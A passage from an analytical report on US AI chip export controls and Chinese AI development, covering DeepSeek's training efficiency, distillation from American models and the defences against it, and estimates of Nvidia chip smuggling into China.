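The lag between Chinese and American models has not closely tracked changes in the export rules. It was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, when Chinese companies could still legally buy the A800 and H800. Chinese developers were therefore far behind before the tighter limits of October 2023 could have had much effect. The lag then shrank as the United States tightened the rules further.

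This is evidence that the controls did not create the lag, but they may still have prolonged it. Chinese companies started late on large language models and might have caught up completely by 2025 with unlimited Nvidia chips. Stockpiles and rented chips also delay the effect of a rule, so the models released in 2024 and 2025 may reflect the rules of 2022 more than those in force at their release.

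### Money as a rival explanation

Chinese AI companies also have much less money than American ones. According to Heffernan, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion disclosed in China. Stanford warns, however, that the Chinese figure leaves out much state-backed funding. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

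Heffernan also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies will spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. That ratio, 7.5 to one, is close to the seven-to-one gap in national compute. If the Chinese companies are spending less simply because they have less money, their compute would be smaller by about this much even without export controls.

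The controls also affect spending, so the match is not proof. A company will not budget for chips it cannot buy, and it cannot earn revenue from customers it lacks the chips to serve. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it acknowledged complaints that the model was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argues that the chip restrictions have most hurt companies' ability to serve users. Weak revenue makes it harder to raise money for the next model.

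Chan, a Brookings fellow who testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, lack compute because of both American export controls and limited capital. The balance between the two causes must differ between companies. Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek's problem was chips, not money, but a start-up that has to raise funds from investors every year may be short of both.

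Comparing two Chinese companies should help to separate the causes, because Alibaba has far more money than Moonshot. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max. Epoch AI scored Moonshot's model at 151.6 and Alibaba's at 150.2, a difference within the margin of error. Alibaba's extra money gave it no visible advantage, which is evidence against money as the main limit. The result does not much support chips as the main limit either, since Alibaba probably had more of those too. Both companies may have been limited mainly by how quickly they could learn from American models, or Alibaba may have used its chips less well.

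### What a steady lag can show

If Chinese models stay seven months behind for years, Chinese developers must be improving as fast as American ones. Effective compute grows on both sides, but China's stays behind by the same multiple. The controls may still have kept that multiple larger than it would have been without them.

*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, argues that the consistent lag of Chinese models behind American ones fits copying better than independent innovation. In its account, Chinese companies copy an American model and then release their own, in a cycle of a few months. Copying would produce a steady lag, but so would a constant ratio between Chinese and American compute or funding. A moderate cut in Chinese developers' chips would lengthen the lag if compute is the main limit. It would barely change the lag if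 they mainly follow American developers, because the lag would then depend on how long copying takes.

A lag measured in months also reflects only the best model on each side, so it can stay short even when a chip shortage severely limits how widely a country can use its models.

The events of late 2026 may provide a better test. On 19 November the United States restricted Chinese companies' rental of large amounts of advanced compute in other countries. A week later Reuters reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, planned for November, was behind schedule, and one source said the new limits could delay it into 2027. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its foreign compute. The rule was only a week old when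 Reuters reported the GLM-5.5 delay, so some of that delay may have other causes. Anthropic and OpenAI had also made distillation harder that autumn.

The two changes should have different effects. Chan told Voice of America that limits on distillation would soon slow updates to existing models, because developers use other models' outputs mostly in the later stages of training. Losing rented compute would mainly hurt the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. If Chinese companies keep updating their models on time in 2027 but release new flagships late, that would point to a shortage of chips.

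## Whether efficiency and distillation can replace chips

Chinese developers build better models than one would expect from their chip supply. More efficient methods and distillation from American models could both help explain this. DeepSeek has described its methods in more detail than most of its rivals. It released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. The models' low reported cost persuaded many people that clever engineering could replace chips.

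### What V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the total as 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 added only 147,000 chip-hours, most of them for R1-Zero, a trial version trained by reinforcement learning (RL) alone.

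| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

The figures are believable for the runs themselves. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's training at about 250 billion operations for each word fragment, or token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that makes 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported time, each H800 had to run at about a fifth of its peak 8-bit speed, which is not unusual.

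But the total leaves out much of what it costs to develop such a model. DeepSeek says in its report that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs, and it also excludes wages. DeepSeek first tried R1's training method on a smaller model, using older A100 chips, and did not count those hours. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours of post-training don't include the hours spent training that model.

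Denain and Wu's figures for three other companies allow a rough estimate of the missing compute. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute spending at DeepSeek as at those companies, the $5.9 million spent on final runs would imply a total of $26 million to $61 million. That is several times the famous figure but still tiny next to the $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024.

The models were good as well as cheap. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, but it answered only 30% of short factual questions correctly, against 47% for o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, including those used to train V3, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

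### How DeepSeek coped with slow links

The H800's links to other chips in the same server are less than half as fast as the H100's. DeepSeek nevertheless chose a mixture-of-experts design, which needs a lot of communication between chips.

An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model picks a few of them for each token. In each of these layers, V3 picks eight of 256 experts and also uses one that all tokens share, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, needs almost ten times as many operations per token in training.

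The drawback is the traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. At each layer, a chip had to send each token to the chips that held the experts chosen for it, then collect the results. Without further measures, the chips would have spent about as much time on this traffic as on computing.

DeepSeek reduced the traffic by letting each token use experts in at most four servers. Each chip could send 200 gigabytes per second to others in its server, but only 50 to chips in other servers. A token with experts in eight servers would have had to cross this slower network eight times. The token crossed the slower network once for each server, and the faster links then carried it to every chip there that needed it.

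The engineers then overlapped most of the remaining delay with computation. Training sends each batch of text forward through the model to make predictions, then backward to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs a batch going forward with another going backward, so that a chip can compute on one while the other's data is in transit. But DeepSeek had to set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the data transfers, which left fewer for computation.

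V3 also does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles a chip's speed, and it halves the data that a chip sends to the experts. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so a few unusually large values can make all the others less accurate. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that a large value affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 adds up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of almost 2% in one test, so it frequently moved the running totals to more precise circuits. In trial runs, the 8-bit models' training error stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit versions.

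Finally, V3 compresses the record that a model keeps of the text so far. It stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. This matters most for serving users and for RL, which both depend heavily on memory.

### Which methods the rules forced

DeepSeek attributes some of its choices to the export rules. Engineers often split a single calculation across several chips, a method called tensor parallelism, but the chips must then constantly exchange results. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek avoided this method in training because the H800's links between chips were too slow. DeepSeek then had to save memory in other ways to make the model fit.

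The rules also limited the size of the cluster. DeepSeek's network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" held the company to just over 2,000. With eight times as many, DeepSeek could in principle have pre-trained V3 in about a week instead of nearly two months, or used eight times the compute in the same two months.

The export rules had less to do with the limit on how many servers a token could visit than people often assume. The bottleneck was the network between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed. Links within a server are about nine times as fast as that network for the H100 and four times as fast for the H800, so an engineer with H100s would have even more reason to keep traffic inside each server.

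Any laboratory would want the other savings, whichever chips it used. Google researchers had described a large mixture-of-experts model before the 2022 controls. The H100 has the same 8-bit arithmetic as the H800 and the same weakness in adding up the results. Compressing a model's record of the text saves memory on every chip.

DeepSeek published these methods, so American developers could use them too, often on better hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not legally buy, can apply separate scales to small groups of numbers in hardware. DeepSeek had to do this in software. Zhao and colleagues also calculate how fast V3 could generate text with different links between chips. The limit is 67 tokens a second for each user on a network like DeepSeek's, and about 1,200 in a rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips. Real systems are slower than both limits, but both calculations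 use the same model, so the roughly 18-fold difference comes from the hardware.

### Inventing better methods

In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether a lab with a tenth of the leading labs' compute could make up the difference. It could invent efficient methods faster than the leaders, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Each route closes the gap only if it helps that lab more than it helps the leaders.

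Jin and colleagues cite Stanford University's finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The drop made older capabilities affordable for Chinese companies, but American companies could also use the cheaper methods to run more powerful models.

A shortage of chips may encourage invention. Ho suggests that a laboratory with small training runs can afford to gamble on a risky method, because a failed run costs it less. One of his examples is GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1. A common older algorithm trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO does without this model. It generates 16 answers to each question and compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

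advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Ho nevertheless doubts that poorer laboratories invent faster, because richer ones can test more ideas and pay more for talent. He puts junior researchers' pay at roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed many of the most important advances, including language models based on the Transformer (the design that nearly all language models use) and the first reasoning models.

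The best evidence that inventing better algorithms takes few chips is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Where an innovation's original paper gave enough detail, he estimated how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps on compute.

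About half of the 36 algorithmic innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half if they had been limited to eight H100s. Nine needed hardly any computation, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers did not have to train a model to check them. Barnett concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware already.

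However, the number of operations needed to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no compute. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. Large Chinese companies can easily find 1,000 H100s, so the controls would limit how many promising ideas they could test at once but would not stop them from testing one.

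Barnett acknowledges that his figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method still works in a large model. DeepSeek's tests of 8-bit arithmetic suggest how much compute those checks can take. Before using 8-bit arithmetic in V3, DeepSeek compared it with 16-bit arithmetic by training a model about the size of V2, V3's predecessor, on roughly a trillion tokens with each. At V2's 155 billion operations per token, the two runs would have taken about 3 × 10²³ operations, or 8% of V3's pre-training compute. That is nearly 8,000 times what Barnett estimates for all the experiments in the original Transformer paper.

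The catalogue also counts every innovation equally, although some save more compute as training runs grow. Ho gives the Transformer as an example. Its inventors needed one machine with eight chips, but the laboratories with the biggest runs gained most from it. If a method doubles the effective compute of a small run and multiplies that of a run ten times larger by five, the gap grows from tenfold to 25-fold, even if the smaller laboratory invented the method.

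R1's training method seems to have worked only on models above a certain size. Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully at contest mathematics. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. The method brought large gains only in models with 32 billion parameters or more. A laboratory that could run only the small experiments might have abandoned it.

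Barnett's study is good evidence that chip limits will not stop Chinese researchers from inventing efficient methods. It does not show that those methods will narrow the gap, because he asked whether algorithms would keep improving, not which country would gain more from the improvements. The study also covers only pre-training, while leading developers now put much more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

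### Copying methods

A laboratory that copies others doesn't have to find out for itself what works. Its researchers can learn from published papers, gossip and colleagues who change jobs. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek had a comparable reasoning model, trained with perhaps a tenth of the compute.

Ho doubts that this could make up for a tenfold gap. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Z.ai also still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still need to do their own research despite copying.

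American and Chinese developers also copy from each other. DeepSeek's RL system used vLLM, an open-source program which, according to Jin and colleagues, lets the same hardware do two to four times as much work. American developers can study DeepSeek's code. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in the United States and China use or discuss Chinese open models at similar rates. Because Chinese companies regularly publish their models and methods, it is harder for them to keep an advantage in efficiency.

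A poorer lab probably still gains more overall from copying than the leaders do, because the leaders make more of the expensive discoveries and keep more of them secret until release. But the poorer lab still needs enough chips to use a copied method at the leaders' scale.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation copies a model's abilities without reproducing the way its developer built it. A laboratory collects answers from a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this with R1, training several of Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1-style reasoning on mathematics and programming. It did not apply reinforcement learning to the students.

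| Model | AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
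| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 32B, RL only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The clearest comparison is between two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, one that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers and one that it trained by RL. The distilled model did better on every test and needed far less computation. Its training examples total about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of V3's pre-training. The RL run lasted more than 10,000 steps with 512 attempts per step, so the model had to write over five million answers.

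The student model must be well pre-trained before distillation starts. Alibaba had already pre-trained the Qwen models, and a laboratory that wants its own frontier model must do this itself. Distillation mainly replaces part of the work that comes after pre-training.

The table also shows that distillation transfers some abilities better than others. The smallest Qwen model beats GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but is far behind it on science and programming. Epoch AI's Ho found the same unevenness when he converted the results into savings of pre-training compute. The saving was several-fold on GPQA Diamond but more than a hundredfold on the MATH problems, so a company could make distillation look much more or less effective by choosing which figure to report.

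For a broader estimate, Ho looked at two other cases. Olmo 3, an open American model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Other improvements contributed, so he treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's effect for that model. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, and voters preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

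Ho tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. This fits the earlier calculation that Chinese laboratories perform as if they had about 3.6 times their actual compute. Both estimates are uncertain, and copied methods could account for some of the difference.

He also lists reasons why distillation might do less. Students much smaller than their teachers lose ability, and he would be surprised if a student one hundredth the size of its teacher kept the same broad skills. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in ordinary use. DeepSeek V4 Pro's uneven results in CAISI's evaluation fit this pattern, although training aimed at popular tests would produce the same pattern without distillation. Finally, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, so the laboratory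 still has to run large-scale RL.

### The dispute over American models

In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Ho estimates that MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens, more than 20 times the amount in DeepSeek's distillation experiment.

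In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names the three companies that Anthropic had accused and also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

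According to the agencies, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They send requests through cloud providers and through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from. If an American company blocks one path, software switches to another. The operators also try to make models reveal their step-by-step reasoning, and they check the answers for signs that the American company has tampered with them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that, according to the advisory, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

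The NSA, FBI and CISA call distillation the core of these Chinese AI companies' development strategy, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. They say it has shortened development, cut costs and narrowed the performance gap. They also dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, saying it omits the true cost of the data DeepSeek took from American models.

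Even 100 billion distilled tokens would be less than 1% of the text V3 was pre-trained on. That is plenty for the later stages of training, where a few billion well-chosen tokens can greatly improve a model's reasoning, but it cannot replace pre-training. Distillation may be "core" to how some companies teach their models to reason or write software, but most of their compute goes to other work.

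China's embassy in Washington called the American complaints a "deliberate attack" on the development of China's AI industry, and Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the accusations were unfounded. CNN asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment but reported no reply from either.

DeepSeek had already addressed part of the question in its paper on R1, where Guo and colleagues write that V3's pre-training data came only from ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but say that DeepSeek did not include such text on purpose. This statement covers only pre-training, and laboratories use distillation mostly in later stages, so both it and the American accusations could be true.

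The paper also reports an experiment that bears on where R1's reasoning came from. DeepSeek applied RL to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed, so the model could not have learned from o1's outputs. After RL, it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. RL can therefore teach a model to reason without a reasoning model to copy. But the experiment cannot show that DeepSeek trained R1 without American outputs, and the model scored far below R1's 79.8%.

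### Defences against distillation

The September advisory urges American companies to verify customers' identities and to look for accounts that run nonstop or reach their usage limits as soon as they open. Companies can also make their answers less useful for training by giving suspicious customers less detailed reasoning, answers in inconsistent styles, or, without telling them, replies from a weaker model. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies also want companies to share information, since a campaign that spreads its requests over several providers may look harmless to each of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for Chinese companies whose distillation amounts to theft.

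These measures can make distillation more expensive, but they are unlikely to end it while companies sell access to their models. Customers need good answers, and a student model can be trained on those same answers. Stricter defences may also worsen service for honest customers. The surest protection is to withhold the best models from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but the developer then loses sales.

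### Following and leading

Distillation alone can bring a laboratory close to the frontier but not past it. Every student model in DeepSeek's table scored below R1, its teacher, on every test. A student can overtake its teacher if its developer adds RL or a stronger base model, but both take chips. Guo and colleagues conclude from their results that distillation is economical and effective, but that further advances may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale RL.

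A developer that trains on a leading model's answers must also wait for that model's release before it can collect them, and then it needs time to train. More chips would shorten the training but not the wait for the release. A moderate cut in its chip supply would therefore hurt it much more if it lost access to American models or tried to take the lead.

Ho also expects the leaders to benefit increasingly from running many copies of their best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 he considered this effect noticeable but not yet decisive. A Chinese laboratory might distil a model that is nearly as good at research, but it would need enough chips to run as many copies. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

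## Chips smuggled into China

Chinese developers use chips efficiently and learn from American models, but they may also have more chips than official sales show. Chinese companies have rented restricted Nvidia chips in other countries, which was largely legal until November 2026, and smugglers have brought others into China in breach of US law. Nobody records the smuggling, so researchers have to estimate its size from court cases, press investigations, online listings and customs data.

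### Estimating a hidden trade

In October 2023, the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) expected that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), also from CNAS, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' descriptions of their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

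Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period, up to the end of 2025, and combines two models. One starts from chips that left legitimate sales channels outside China, and the other from the market for restricted chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two models should give similar totals.

For the first model, Epoch AI added up the chips in public smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The total was about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the computing power. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for allegations that may be wrong and for undiscovered smuggling.

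The second adjustment greatly affects the estimate, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the chips missing from Megaspeed did. Using the midpoint of each range reduces the total to about 190,000 H100e. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000. Epoch AI's central guess is that roughly a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, which would make the true total four times as large, or about 600,000. The full model's median is about 530,000.

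The same calculation gives 190,000 H100e if 80% of smuggling has come to light and 1.5 million if 10% has. The full model's 90% range is almost the same, at 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate could account for nearly all of its width. Epoch AI based its guess at that rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects investigators to detect chip smuggling more often than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but the detection rate is the most important number in the model, and the evidence for it still comes from other crimes.

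The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for companies that import chips for themselves. The model's median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The top of the range is high because the model sometimes combines many sellers with very large sales per seller.

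Epoch AI averaged the two models, giving more weight to the first, and published a median estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

The combined range is narrower than either model's own range, which is justified only if the two models go wrong for different reasons. Both rely on some of the same cases and press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

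### Checking the estimate

CNAS made the main earlier estimate for 2024, and ChinaTalk made one for 2025. The table compares their medians with Epoch AI's.

| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

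The estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes smugglers carried newer chips. It counts about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 as Blackwells, and a B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

The similar results are weaker support than they appear because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. The estimates can also change substantially with a single case. Adding the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

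Customs records offer a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices and mix of chips that Epoch AI assumed for Supermicro, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. But two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of counting goods in transit, and some servers contain no restricted chips. The gap is therefore consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it. It also covers only one route, and some of the same chips may appear in the diversion cases.

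Some published figures are much higher. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia hardware with a power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China. It did not publish a chip count, but Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides 1.5 gigawatts by the rated power of a single chip to get 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. The number of chips would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts also includes power for cooling, networking and the rest of each server.

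Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, credits Epoch AI with an estimate that about two million advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nothing in Epoch AI's smuggling report supports that figure, which is more than four times the report's own estimate and nearly twice the top of its range, 1.09 million chips.

Fernholz also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of leading Chinese models and found signs that developers had trained Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 on Blackwell chips. This helps show which chips the developers used, but not where the chips were, and both companies could have rented them abroad.

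### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

The clearest proven case of chip smuggling into China is small. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s. The local US attorney called it the first conviction in an AI chip diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The $160 million in that headline covers all the chips Hsu bought or tried to buy. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reported that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips in the case, or about 0.3% of its central estimate of total smuggling.

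The Supermicro case is far larger. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the California company, and two other people connected with it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

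Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but they specify the value of those shipments only for the weeks in spring 2025. News reports often give the whole $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled.

One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is a fugitive. The plea establishes Sun's part in a conspiracy, but not the others' guilt or how many servers reached China. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which denies knowing about the scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* names Alibaba as the reported recipient, which Alibaba denies.

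Megaspeed, a Singapore company that belonged to Nvidia's partner network, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia accounted for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI uses the difference to estimate that up to 50,000 were diverted. The range for this case starts at zero because chips missing from a count in Malaysia are not necessarily in China. Nobody has proved in court that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

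In November 2026 The Information made a much larger allegation, according to Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*. It alleged that at least 240,000 chips worth about $7.5 billion, mostly H100s and H200s, had gone to China since 2023 with the help of Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. If this is right, these chips plus half of the Supermicro servers would exceed the low end of Epoch AI's range, and its central estimate may be too low.

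Reuters examined 110 internal Megaspeed contracts from 2024 and 2025, including $13.3 billion of deals for Nvidia equipment, according to Sostav's *Megaspeed, оказавшаяся в центре скандала, заключила контракты на $13,3 млрд*. The contracts show that Megaspeed connected suppliers of advanced chips in Southeast Asia with Chinese companies that needed computing power, but they don't show whether any hardware reached China or who ultimately used the chips.

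The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. A listing restricts trade and does not prove a crime. By then the case had become a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive after news of an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the listing. China calls the spying accusation groundless. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The other listed companies include Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports Alibaba's statement that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

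### Why enforcement is difficult

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before the Commerce Department restricted it. The department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025.

When the department finally listed Megaspeed, it left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods, such as the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. Chris McGuire argued that the listing would therefore have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Because the listing also means that officials will refuse Megaspeed's licence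 applications by default, the omission matters mainly for less powerful chips.

BIS has little money for enforcement. In 2025 CNAS compared BIS's annual enforcement budget of about $55 million with the roughly $140 million that smugglers had probably earned from just three reported cases. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while BIS took on controls against Russia as well as China. For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House asked Congress to raise BIS's whole budget from $191 million to $313 million. More inspectors would help only if they could detect smuggling. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived both the manufacturer's auditors and a Commerce Department official who inspected the servers.

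Selling the chips is legal in China, so American investigators can do little once the chips arrive there. Sellers can advertise openly, which makes the resale model possible because journalists and researchers can find them and ask about their stock.

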